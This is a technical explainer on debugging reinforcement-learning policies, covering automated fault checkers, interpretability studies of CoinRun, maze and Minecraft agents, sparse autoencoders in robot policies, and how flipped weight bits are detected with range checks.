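|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres | 240 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Metres | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Millimetres, mean subtracted | 0 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Both inputs standardised | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Converting to metres gives the angle more influence, but the position still has an offset of 48 because its mean and spread shrink together. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, and the units start to switch on and off. However, they respond almost entirely to the position, so their active fractions would look healthy while the policy still ignored the pole. Standardising solves both problems by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its spread:

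x′ = (x − mean) / spread

To confirm the repair, the developer can run the same untrained network on the same states before and after the change. With all four observations standardised, most first-layer units should be active on roughly 20% to 80% of states. Shifting only the angle by 0.05 radians should now visibly change the activations, and restoring the old scaling should bring the symptom back. The last step is to retrain from scratch with several seeds, since weights learned from inputs in millimetres don't suit the new inputs.

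Standardising a sensor's reading produces NaN if the reading never changes, because the formula divides by the spread, which is zero. Code usually avoids this by adding a tiny number to the spread, but a constant reading may also mean the sensor is stuck.

### Automated checks

TFCheck, the library that buffers each unit's latest outputs, automates several of these tests. It checks whether training changes every set of weights and whether activations stay within the range of their function, which for a ReLU means they are never negative. It also flags dead and saturated units, and warns when the average update to a layer is smaller than 0.01% or larger than 10% of its average weight.

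Ben Braiek and Khomh tried TFCheck on 15 faulty programs. Four were real, seven were mutants (correct programs with one line changed), and they wrote the other four themselves. The activation checks fired only on programs they had written to trigger them: a ten-layer sigmoid network that saturated, a network with huge negative biases, and a network with a layer missing its activation function. In the real programs and the mutants, the warnings came from the weights, gradients and loss. The experiment shows that the activation checks work, but not that they catch many bugs in practice.

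The same two researchers later built a more thorough tool, TheDeepChecker, which Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, describe. It works in three phases:

1. Before training, it checks the data and the untrained network. For instance, it looks for constant or unscaled inputs, identical initial weights, and an implausible initial loss.
2. It trains the network on a single small batch, which any sound program should be able to fit, and monitors the activations, weights and gradients.
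3. It trains on the full data and checks the parts that one batch can't test, such as the shuffling of examples.

The second phase counts a unit as dead if the 95th percentile of its recent outputs is below 0.00001, and reports a layer if more than half its units are dead. It reports saturation when more than half the units in a layer have a ρ (the saturation measure described earlier) above 0.95. It also checks that the standard deviation of a layer's activations is between 0.5 and 2. To avoid false alarms, it reports a problem only if the problem persists.

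These thresholds come from supervised learning and need to be used carefully in control tasks. A unit that fires only in the 3% of states where the pole is about to fall would count as dead. Bu and colleagues' HalfCheetah critics, in which more than three quarters of the units were dead, would set off the alarm even though the agents were still learning.

Ben Braiek and Khomh injected coding bugs into three networks: a small one that predicts cars' fuel efficiency, a digit classifier, and a deeper image classifier. In 23 of the 26 faulty programs, TheDeepChecker raised a warning that pointed to the injected bug. They report a precision of 90% and a recall of 96.4%, but these figures are based on individual warnings, including warnings about general signs of poor training.

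One of the bugs, unscaled inputs, resembles the millimetre example. Removing input scaling raised the small network's error from under 1.85 to 24.2 and cut the digit classifier's accuracy from 99.35% to 11.35%. The deeper network normalises its own activations, and its accuracy fell only from 89.15% to 85%. Built-in normalisation can therefore hide a scaling bug from anyone who looks only at the score. TheDeepChecker flagged the unscaled inputs in all three networks and an excessive spread of activations in two of them.

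In another case, the bug slightly raised the digit classifier's accuracy, to 99.45%. The code computed probabilities across the images in a batch instead of across the ten possible digits. TheDeepChecker found the error by checking gradients. The loss for one image should not depend on another image's pixels, so its gradient with respect to those pixels should be zero, but it wasn't. The same test would work on a policy, because changing one observation in a batch should not change the actions for the others, unless the network normalises across the batch during training.

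In most of these programs, the warning that identified the bug came from the inputs, outputs, loss or gradients, and hidden activations mainly provided supporting evidence. An exception was a bug that distorted the training images, which TheDeepChecker detected by comparing the loss and activation patterns of networks trained with and without the distortion.

Similar tools exist for ordinary deep-learning programs. According to Bouchoucha and colleagues, DeepDiagnosis reports symptoms and proposes fixes, while DeepFD treats locating the fault as a learning problem.

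### Which bugs leave a trace

Knowing what goes wrong in real programs helps us judge how useful activations are for debugging reinforcement learning. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) went through 329 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 432 resolved issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. They discarded general programming errors, library bugs and cases with an unclear cause. This left 27 faults specific to reinforcement learning, which they sorted into 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had met.

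The last column of the table is an inference from how each fault works, not a finding of the study.

| Fault type | Respondents who had met it | Likely trace in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Environment not advanced | 37% | The same activations at every step |
| End of episode missing or wrongly detected | 58% | Nothing specific |
| Environment not reset or closed | 63% | Possibly unusual activations after an episode should have ended |
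| No exploration | 89% | Nothing specific, though the agent's states may be very similar |
| Poor exploration rate | 89% | Nothing specific, though the agent's states may be very similar |
| Wrong update rule | 89% | Nothing specific |
| Networks updated too often or too rarely | 84% | Visible if the developer also records the target network |
| Wrong network updated | 84% | Unchanged activations on the probe set |
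| Wrong gradients | 68% | Unchanged activations if the gradients are zero, otherwise nothing specific |
| Wrong output layer | 47% | Outputs of the wrong number or kind |
| Wrong activation function on the output | 58% | Outputs confined to the wrong range |

The clearest cases are faults that disconnect part of the program or restrict a layer's range. For example, a sigmoid function outputs only values between 0 and 1. If a cart-pole critic ends in a sigmoid, it can never output the correct value of 100 for a pole that doesn't fall, and a histogram of its outputs immediately shows that none exceeds 1.

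By contrast, the three types of bug reported by the most respondents leave no specific trace. A network trained with a wrong update rule may be healthy but learn the wrong thing. Too little exploration may lower the effective rank of the activations, but so can a skilled policy that keeps the pole upright. Plotting the exploration rate is a much simpler way to find that bug.

The survey is too small to show how common each fault is. Only 9% of the people Nikanjam and colleagues contacted replied, and there are fewer than three real examples per type on average. They also left out faults in data preprocessing, reasoning that an agent collects its own data instead of using a fixed training set. Their taxonomy therefore omits the millimetre bug, although it is one of the easiest to see in the activations. Missing hidden activation functions and wrong initial weights appear only in the part of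 the taxonomy they took from an earlier study of deep learning.

Nikanjam and colleagues also wrote DRLinter, which looks for these faults without running the program. It turns the source code of a DQN program into a graph of its parts, such as the environment, the two networks and the exploration rule, and searches the graph for missing connections or suspicious values. For example, DRLinter reports a fault if nothing advances the environment after the program initialises it. It takes less than two seconds per program. It found the injected faults in all 15 artificial programs and 75% of the known faults in six real ones, with no false alarms. It missed an unsuitable activation function in a program that plays Pong, for example, because the graph leaves out the details of the networks.

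### RLExplorer

Bouchoucha and colleagues used this taxonomy as the starting point for RLExplorer (2024), which attaches to a training program, collects rewards, actions, states, weights and other data, and runs checks at regular intervals during training. Some checks apply only to the first 20% of episodes, when the agent should be exploring, and others only to the last 20%, when its behaviour should have settled. When a check fails, RLExplorer prints a warning with possible causes and remedies.

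The published table contains 24 checks, none of which examines a hidden layer. Several monitor the rewards, the actions and how random the actions are. Others check whether the program updates the target network on time and calculates the targets correctly. The check most similar to an activation test compares the network's outputs on a fixed batch before and after an update, and warns if they change too much. Another simple check flags observations outside the range from −10 to 10. It would catch a cart position of 2,400 millimetres but not one of 2.4 metres, although both have the same offset.

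RLExplorer also includes checks on activations, weights, biases and gradients, adapted from Ben Braiek and Khomh's work. Bouchoucha and colleagues don't report which faults these checks found, so their results are weak evidence that activation checks themselves find faults.

Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, nine of them for cart-pole, and it correctly diagnosed 10 of the 12 known faults. It increased running time by 16% on average, ranging from 3% to 25%. Six of the 11 programs also appear in Nikanjam and colleagues' list of real faulty programs, so the checks and the test cases partly come from the same source. RLExplorer sometimes gave additional warnings, which seemed related to the main fault, but the researchers did not systematically measure the false alarm rate.

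One of the two faults it missed was in the same Pong program that DRLinter had failed on. The developer had left out the ReLU after the second and third convolutional layers. A histogram of those layers' outputs would probably have revealed this at once, because without a ReLU about half the values in a newly initialised layer are negative.

The other was a wrong calculation of the discounted reward in a cart-pole program. This kind of error may not show in the activations, since the network can work properly while learning from incorrect rewards. RLExplorer warned that the agent's uncertainty wasn't falling and that its rewards stayed low, but neither warning pointed to the calculation. Calculating the discounted rewards of a short episode by hand and comparing them with the program's would have revealed the error.

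Bouchoucha and colleagues also gave RLExplorer to the 15 practitioners who had already searched the small cart-pole program by hand. With the tool and ten more minutes, they diagnosed another 3.13 of the five planted faults on average, 3.6 times as many as they had by hand. Everyone used RLExplorer second, on a program they already knew, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. A fairer test would have given half the group the tool first, or used a different program for each round.

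## Finding faults in what a policy has learned to detect

A policy can have no dead units, a normal effective rank and bug-free training code, and still respond to the wrong thing. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up an object that always appears against the same background texture. If the texture is easier to learn than the object's shape and position, the policy may come to depend on it. In a policy without this fault, the texture makes no difference to the action:

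P(action | object, texture) = P(action | object)

A developer who suspects that the policy relies on the texture can test this by changing the texture. Knowing what to suspect is harder, because the return looks fine as long as the object and the texture appear together. Inspecting the policy's features can suggest what to test. A feature here is a unit in a layer, or a weighted combination of several units, that responds to a particular property of the observation.

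### Coins and buzzsaws in CoinRun

Several later studies build on *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), in which Hilton and colleagues analysed an agent that plays CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels, avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies, to reach a coin at the far right. After about 2 billion steps of PPO training, it failed about 1 in 200 levels. The coin is the only reward, so the critic's value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

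Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because the others were much harder to interpret. They worked as follows:

1. Record the layer on a few thousand observations from the agent's own play, and arrange the activations in a matrix with one row per position in each picture and one column per filter.
2. Split the matrix approximately into two smaller matrices without negative entries. One lists a few directions, each a weighted combination of filters, and the other gives the strength of each direction at each position.
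3. For each direction, collect the patches of screen where it is strongest, and name it after what they have in common.

One direction responded most strongly to coins, and others to buzzsaws, enemies or the ends of platforms. But the patches don't show whether a feature affects the output. For that, the researchers used attribution, which divides an output of the network among the activations in a layer. If F computes the value estimate from the layer's activations h, the share of activation hᵢ is

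Rᵢ = hᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hᵢ)(αh) dα

The integral is the average slope of the value estimate with respect to hᵢ as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size. The shares add up to F(h) − F(0), the difference between the value estimate at the actual activations and the estimate when they are all zero.

The simpler method of multiplying each activation by the slope at its current size can give the wrong answer. Suppose a coin feature raises the value estimate by 10 percentage points as its activation grows from 0 to 1, and has no further effect above 1. At an activation of 2, the slope is zero, so the product is zero. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 5 points per unit of activation, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 10 points.

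Hilton and colleagues looked for mistakes by using a longer-range version of δ to find steps where the outcome differed sharply from the critic's estimate. In one case the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background. These errors, which the researchers call hallucinations, were too brief to change what the agent did, so the analysis explained errors in the critic's estimate but not a failure of the policy.

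The researchers then tested their reading by editing the weights. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, the edit removes the part of each activation vector that lies along v before the next layer uses it:

h′ = h − v(v·h)/‖v‖²

Since v consisted almost entirely of one filter, this is close to setting that filter's outgoing weights to zero. If the feature detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, broken down by what the agent hit.

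| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits mostly had the effects expected from the labels. Removing the second feature also led to more collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The last row shows that the interpretation was incomplete. Removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

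Not every policy has features that people can interpret. Hilton and colleagues trained more agents on fixed sets of levels, varying the number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The table shows averages over two agents for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
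| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

When the agent was trained on only 100 levels, its features responded to irrelevant background objects, and it seemed to have memorised how long each level takes. Features that make no sense may therefore be a sign of memorisation. But these judgments were subjective, and the two researchers' figures for one agent were 52.5% and 8.75%. Testing the agent on new levels is a more direct way to detect memorisation.

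### The coin or the end of the level

In training, the CoinRun coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent that ran to the end collected it every time. When Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues later moved the coin to random positions, their own agents usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles. Hilton and colleagues' published agent did the same, although its coin feature had seemed to show that it had learned to go for coins.

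Attribution can't reliably separate two things that always occur together. Hilton and colleagues had already noted that both coins and long walls appear at the end of every level. If reaching the end of a level should raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point each for the coin and the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would produce similar estimates with very different attributions.

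Langosco and colleagues repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and none of the directions they found responded to coins in every context. In one episode they tracked, the value estimate reacted far more strongly to the approaching end wall than to the coin.

This might suggest that the network never had a proper coin feature. Hilton commented on the experiments and gave several reasons to be careful, mostly to do with the inputs:

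- The new levels came from a different version of CoinRun, without the two squares in the corner of the screen that indicate the agent's velocity. The network had trained with those squares, so every observation was unfamiliar, even apart from the coin.
- Langosco and colleagues used the new levels both to choose the directions and to calculate the attributions. A coin direction could still exist but have too little attribution there to make the list. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on normal levels and then calculating their attributions on the new ones.
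- Lower attribution has two possible causes. The coin feature may respond less, or later layers may give its response less weight.
- The strongest patches can exaggerate a minor ingredient. In the original analysis, all the patches for one direction contained buzzsaws, but the direction often responded to platforms without any.

Unfamiliar inputs can make a feature seem to disappear, as with other measurements on a probe set. A developer can check the third point by recording the coin feature's activation separately from its attribution.

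### A maze agent drawn to the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agents often went to the corner anyway. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues analyzed one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

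They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the straight-line and path distances from the cheese to the fork. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by.

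A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues picked out 11 by inspection whose activations seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To test this, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones recorded on another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, these replacements changed the most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the recorded maze had the cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

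Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. With this edit, the typical probability of each step along the path to the target was 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must also represent the cheese's position in other ways.

Inspecting activation maps does not reliably show that a network lacks a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected maps from a network of the same family and found none that singled out the cheese, though they may have looked at an earlier layer. They got more information from a test of behaviour, in which they removed the cheese from a maze and the agent still moved up, towards the corner, with a probability above 80%.

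It is still unclear what draws this agent to the corner, which a developer would need to know to repair it. Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting the difference from the agent's activations made it much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner sent the agent there more often, but subtracting it didn't make the agent go there less.

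### When a picture is not a cause

The main objection to this kind of analysis is that an attractive picture may not show what causes the network's behavior. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output, often by blurring or covering each part and measuring the change. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game agents that relied on such maps and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

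Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible claims of their own, using versions of Atari games that let them set the game state directly. In Breakout, the map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball through it. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map seemed to highlight enemies near the player more than distant ones, but moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to the highlighting.

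The third claim concerned Amidar's score display, which was often as prominent on the saliency map as the player. Changing the displayed number reduced the reward, typically because the agent died early, so the display did affect its behaviour. Amidar is deterministic, and the agent may have used the score to track its progress along a memorised route. This dependence on the display is a real fault, and the map helped reveal it. However, the highlighting looked much the same whether the change did a lot of harm or only a little. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining.

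Researchers can test a picture by changing the network, as Hilton and colleagues did with their weight edits. These tests also need careful interpretation, especially when the change has no effect. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty with VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, trained first on videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning.

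VPT starts each game by chopping down a tree. Jucys and colleagues knew that vision networks often recognise objects by misleading cues, so they built a tree whose trunk was a villager in brown clothes, held still by invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death. The researchers discovered this behaviour by staging the scene. The activations only supported their explanation afterwards, when a visualisation of the fifth convolutional layer showed no clear boundary between villager and tree.

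They also recorded 300 frames in which the agent attacked the villager, then looked up and chopped the logs above him. On each frame, they set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from recent frames, to zero in turn. These ablations meaningfully changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain, not when the probability was near 0% or 100%. The outputs may still matter in those cases, since several may do the same job. Ablation is more informative on states where the action is in doubt, or when groups of units are removed together.

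They tried to fix this by allowing attacks only when the agent gave attacking a probability of at least 99%. The agent then left the villager alone but, as a side effect, later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

An intervention that does change the action can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026), which is about neural networks in general, shows that an intervention can link directions that have no causal connection in normal operation. Suppose one unit outputs 2 when a coin is visible and 0 otherwise, but has no outgoing weights. A second unit strongly affects the action but always outputs 1, so neither unit passes information about coins to the action.

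Suppose a researcher treats the sum of the two units as a coin feature, since it is 3 with a coin and 1 without. To set the sum to 3 in a picture without a coin, the researcher raises both units by 1, from (0, 1) to (1, 2). The action changes, but only because the second unit now has a value it never takes in normal play. Testing the units separately, or checking that edited activations stay within their usual range, would expose this mistake.

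### Probes and sparse autoencoders in robot policies

Recent studies apply these methods to robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) examined three such policies: OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA.

One of their tools is the linear probe, which has nothing to do with the probe set. It is a small classifier that predicts a known fact from a layer's activations, such as whether the robot is holding a bowl:

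p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The developer labels some recordings, fits w and b to them, and tests the probe on other episodes. If the probe works, the information is present in the layer, but the policy may not use it. In cart-pole, a probe could probably recover the cart's position even from an untrained network, because the position is one of the inputs, so it helps to fit the same probe to an untrained copy. On a real robot, Ahmed and colleagues' probes detected every concept tested in π0.5, whereas a probe on the action-producing part of an untrained copy did no better than chance.

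A probe can only find what the developer has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is useful because networks often represent more properties than a layer has units, so that each unit responds to a mixture. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions u₁, u₂, … and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0

Here c is a constant vector and αᵢ is the strength of feature i. Training minimises

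‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Ahmed and colleagues used four times as many directions as the layer has units. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a more direct way to limit the number of active features, which is to keep only the 64 strongest of 2,048.

The features still need names. Researchers often choose them by looking at the strongest examples, which carries the risk Hilton described. Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed rule instead. They automatically labelled every frame with facts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if the matching fact was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired in episodes not used to choose the name.

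This check matters because, according to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier work by Swann and colleagues found that most features in such policies fire only in a narrow set of episodes, with at most one in ten classed as general. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the method, because Swann and colleagues averaged each frame's activations into a single vector before fitting the autoencoder.

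Next, Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, 12 of the 14 motion features moved the arm in the direction they were named for, raising the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the features moved the arm the opposite way. Holding the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while holding random features gave 48%. A feature can therefore predict an action accurately even when strengthening it makes that action less likely.

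*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a small change in feature strength can switch the success rate from low to high, and that setting the strength slightly too high can make a real arm unstable. Amplifying one randomly chosen feature also made the robot lift a bowl higher, so an effect like this means little unless it is compared with the effects of other random features.

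For debugging, the main attraction is the prospect of explaining individual failures. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, a video doesn't show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the one for "gripper near bowl" is off, Ahmed and colleagues' method attributes the failure to an early decision to close.

Ahmed and colleagues' method was much better at detecting failures than at explaining them. On simulated tasks with π0.5, an alarm based on named features had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one based on all the activations, and it gave false alarms in 3% of successful episodes instead of 6%. But the explanations identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record, and in 3 of 8 cases on a real robot. Ahmed and colleagues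 blame their list of concepts, which doesn't cover every phase of the tasks.

Features that cause a failure are also hard to distinguish from features that respond to it. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are more closely associated with a type of failure or with success. But a feature that is active in failed episodes may only be responding to the result, such as an arm hovering over an empty table. A feature that changes before the robot goes wrong is more likely to be a cause. Ahmed and colleagues' alarm on π0.5 typically went off 10 steps after the failure had begun, so some of the features behind it may be responding to the failure rather than causing it.

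## Corrupted weights and range checks

A policy with sensible features can still fail if something changes its weights after training. Radiation, an unstable supply voltage or a worn memory cell can flip a bit in a stored weight. The result is usually still a valid number, so the program keeps running without an error message. The damage to the policy depends mainly on which bit flips.

### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.05

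Training libraries commonly store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign S, eight hold an exponent code E, and 23 hold a fraction F:

w = (−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F)

A weight of 0.05 has S = 0, E = 122 and F = 0.6, since 0.05 = 1.6 × 2^−5. In binary, 122 is 01111010. Flipping the leading 0 adds 128 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2^128 and gives about 1.7 × 10^37. Flipping the next bit, a 1, subtracts 64 from E and divides the weight by 2^64.

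To see how this affects an action, suppose the weight connects two units of the cart-pole policy. The first is the unit from earlier that responds to a pole falling to the right, and its activation is 0.7. The second is a ReLU unit in the second layer. The weight contributes 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 to the second unit's sum, and the other inputs bring the sum to 0.5. The second unit affects only the output for pushing right, with a weight of 0.4. In this state the outputs are 0.2 for left and 1.2 for right, so the healthy policy pushes right with a probability of 73.1%.

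| Flipped bit | New weight | Sum in the second-layer unit | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.5 | 73.1% |
| Sign | −0.05 | 0.43 | 72.6% |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^37 | 1.2 × 10^37 | 100% |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−21 | 0.465 | 72.8% |
| Sixth exponent bit | 0.8 | 1.025 | 77.0% |
| Top fraction bit | 0.034 | 0.489 | 73.0% |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.05 − 4 × 10^−9 | 0.5 | 73.1% |

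Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the sum by about 3 × 10^−9, which rounding usually removes. Flipping the top exponent bit makes the policy push right every time. That is the correct direction here, but if the outgoing weight were −0.4, the policy would push left every time and drop the pole.

The damage also depends on the state. When the pole falls left, the first unit outputs zero, so multiplying by 1.7 × 10^37 still gives zero, and a recording made only in those states would look healthy. If the first unit's activation rose above 20, the product would exceed the largest 32-bit float and become infinite, and later calculations could turn it into NaN. A tanh unit in the second layer would limit the damage by outputting 1. Its activation would then look saturated, but its pre-activation would still be enormous.

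Flipping the same bit can have a very different effect on another weight. The first unit gives the pole's angle a weight of 10, whose top exponent bit is already 1. Flipping that bit shrinks the weight to almost zero, so the unit stops responding to the angle. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a flip also depends on the original value in a small image classifier. Flipping a given bit in one layer's activations hardly affected accuracy for some values and reduced it sharply for others.

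Most weights are small, so the top exponent bit is usually the dangerous one. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped random bits in three standard image classifiers that used 32-bit numbers. At least 99.5% of the weight faults that changed a classification were flips of the top exponent bit. Flips in the fraction bits never changed a classification.

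### Setting the range

Since the most harmful flips tend to produce enormous numbers, a developer can look for values outside the normal range:

1. Find the smallest value a and the largest value b in each layer of the healthy network.
2. Add a margin on both sides.
3. While the policy is in use, compare each new value with these bounds.
4. If a value falls outside, raise an alarm, clip it to the nearest bound, set it to zero, or skip the operation that uses it.

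The check can cover weights, activations or both. The weight range can be read from the saved file, but measuring the activation range requires a probe set. If the bounds contain every healthy weight, a weight check on a frozen policy never gives a false alarm. It finds the damaged cart-pole weight whichever way the pole falls. An activation check detects that damage only when the pole falls to the right, but it can also detect a brief calculation error that leaves the weights intact.

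In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) use a margin of 10%, so a layer whose weights run from a to b has the bounds (1.1a, 1.1b). If the weights run from −0.4 to 0.5, the bounds are −0.44 and 0.55. Of the 32 possible single-bit flips in a weight of 0.05, only two give values outside these bounds (1.7 × 10^37 and 0.8). In the cart-pole example, these two flips also change the action probabilities most.

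The rule widens the range on both sides only if a is negative and b is positive. If the healthy values run from 0.2 to 1, the bounds are 0.22 and 1.1, so a healthy value of 0.21 would trigger an alarm. This rarely matters for weights, because most layers have both positive and negative ones. The outputs of a ReLU layer start at 0, and 1.1 × 0 is still 0, which is harmless because they cannot be negative. For other values it is safer to base the margin on the width of the range:

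lower bound = a − 0.1(b − a)

upper bound = b + 0.1(b − a)

For values from 0.2 to 1, this gives 0.12 and 1.08.

The code also has to handle NaN. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that flags values above the upper bound or below the lower one will miss NaN. The developer can instead test whether the value lies between the bounds and flag it if that test fails.

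### How well activation bounds work

Geissler and colleagues give the most detailed figures on activation checks, though for image classifiers rather than control policies. They set the activation bounds using the classifiers' training images (143,000 for the main dataset) and confirmed that the bounds triggered no alarms on their fault-free test images. They then flipped one random bit per image.

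The bounds caught between 98.9% and 99.7% of the weight faults that changed a classification, depending on the network, and at least 99.4% of such faults in the activations. Nearly every alarm for a weight fault coincided with a wrong answer or a numerical failure such as NaN. For activation faults, up to 18% of the alarms without a numerical failure came from faults that left the classification unchanged.

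The researchers also compared ways of handling out-of-range activations. For each image, they flipped ten sign or exponent bits in the weights, which made the unprotected networks misclassify at least half the images they had previously classified correctly. Setting out-of-range activations to zero reduced this share to about 1% or less. Clipping them to the bound was much less effective, especially in the two shallower networks. One damaged weight in a convolutional layer can push a large part of a filter's output over the bound, and clipping leaves that area at the highest normal value, which later layers may treat as a strong feature.

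A control policy may respond differently from an image classifier, which processes each image independently. A policy's wrong action changes the next state, and the policy may have time to correct the mistake or may already have collided with a wall.

### Damaged policies in a maze and in the air

Wan and colleagues tested both possibilities in a simple grid maze and a drone simulator. The maze agent moves up, down, left or right, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering a trap. They trained one version with a table of action values and another with a neural network, storing the numbers in 8 bits, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

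They simulated brief faults by flipping random bits, and permanent ones by fixing bits at 0 or 1. The bit error rate is the share of bits affected. For example, if the cart-pole policy used 8-bit numbers, a rate of 0.2% would affect about 21 of its 10,256 bits. The table gives the results for the neural network.

| Fault | During training | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Little effect at low rates early in training, more harm at high rates later on | Negligible if they last one step, harmful if they stay in memory |
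| Bits stuck at 0 | Negligible effect up to a rate of 0.7% | Less harmful than bits stuck at 1 |
| Bits stuck at 1 | Training fails noticeably even at 0.2% | Much more harmful than bits stuck at 0 |

The network's weights contained about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so a random bit stuck at 0 usually changed nothing. A bit stuck at 1 was much more likely to create a large weight.

Further training could repair the damage from random bit flips. When Wan and colleagues injected flips in episode 900, both versions eventually returned to a success rate above 95%, though the tabular version took about twice as many episodes. A few runs with flips even ended with better policies than fault-free runs, perhaps because the flips acted as extra exploration. Permanent faults were harder to overcome, and once enough bits were stuck, another 1,000 episodes brought no obvious improvement.

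Wan and colleagues did not use a range check during training. They assumed a brief fault if the reward dropped by more than 25% within 50 episodes, and a permanent one if it was still below half its maximum after exploration had settled at its lowest rate. After a brief fault, the program raised the exploration rate:

new rate = old rate + α × min(d, d × t/T)

Here d is the drop in reward as a share of the maximum, t is the episode of the fault, and T is the number of episodes exploration normally takes to settle, which was 100. For the neural network, α was 0.4. If the reward drops by half of its maximum in episode 50, the exploration rate rises by 0.1. From episode 100 onwards, the same drop raises it by 0.2.

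This made almost all brief faults before episode 800 harmless, but it reduced the effect of permanent faults by only 10%. The method relies on the reward, so it also can't tell a hardware fault from other causes.

In the harder drone task, the drone flew through simulated indoor spaces using a front-facing camera, chose among 25 actions, and had to cover as much distance as possible before hitting something. Wan and colleagues trained its network offline and then fine-tuned the last two layers in the simulator. As in the maze, bit flips did more damage when they were more frequent and when they occurred later in training, and bits stuck at 1 did more damage than bits stuck at 0.

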